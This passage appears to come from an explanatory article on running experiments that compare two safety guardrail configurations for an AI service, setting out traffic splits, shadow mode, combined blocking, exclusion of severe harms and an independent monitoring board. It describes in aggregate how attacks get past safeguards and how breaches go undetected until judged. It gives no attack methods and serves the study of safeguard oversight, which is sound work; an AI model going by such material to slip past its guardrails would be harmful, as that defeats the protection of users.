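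The company can also change how much traffic the weaker arm gets, or learn from answers that it generates but withholds. The table assumes that B is better and that attacks are independent. The last two designs use the overlap from the shadow-mode example, where four attacks a day succeed against A and two against B, including one that succeeds against both.

| Design | Duration | Breaches compared with all traffic on B |
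|---|---|---|
| Half the traffic on A, half on B | 23 days | 23 more |
| 10% on A, 90% on B | 57 days | 11 more |
| A live, B in shadow, with withheld answers | 7 days | 14 more |
| Block whatever A or B would block, with withheld answers | 7 days | 7 fewer |

Shadow mode takes no protection away from anyone, but it allows 14 additional breaches here because everyone waits a week for B. Blocking whatever either configuration would block is safer, because only the one attack a day that gets past both A and B succeeds. To compare the two, the company needs withheld answers only for the requests on which they disagree. If each configuration flags 5,000 conversations a day and both flag 4,000 of the same ones, this approach blocks 1,000 more conversations a day than B alone, nearly all of them harmless.

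This design addresses the complaint about the hospital director because everyone gets both protections. It has the usual limits of withheld answers, so it can't show what attackers would do next if they faced B alone. For a company that can use it, the main remaining reason to have a less protected arm is to observe how attackers adapt, and 23 days is a short time for that.

If the company still wants a live comparison, it can exclude severe harms from the experiment. Both arms then block any request about a severe harm, such as biological weapons, that either configuration flags, and they differ only in how they treat other requests. Some severe attacks will still get past both configurations, but these would have succeeded under either one alone. The choice of arm therefore adds no severe breaches, but the experiment provides no evidence about which configuration would handle severe attacks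 better.

Stopping rules limit the damage when one arm is much worse than expected. The company can use a sequential test and add a rule that a single severe breach ends the experiment. But neither can stop the experiment until somebody finds the breaches. If a faulty configuration causes 20 breaches a day and the judge takes a week to confirm them, about 140 will happen before the rule can take effect.

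Someone also has to apply the rules, and the company's own staff have reasons to delay ending an experiment. The team that built B wants to launch it, and fewer refusals help sales. In large drug trials, an independent data monitoring board often does this job. It sees the results for each arm during the trial and can recommend ending it. A board for guardrail experiments could approve the severity exclusions and the largest acceptable increase in breaches beforehand, check the judge's verdicts in both arms, and make sure the company reports unwelcome results. Its members would need access to some very sensitive conversations, and the authority to switch everyone to the safer configuration without the agreement of the team that designed the other one.
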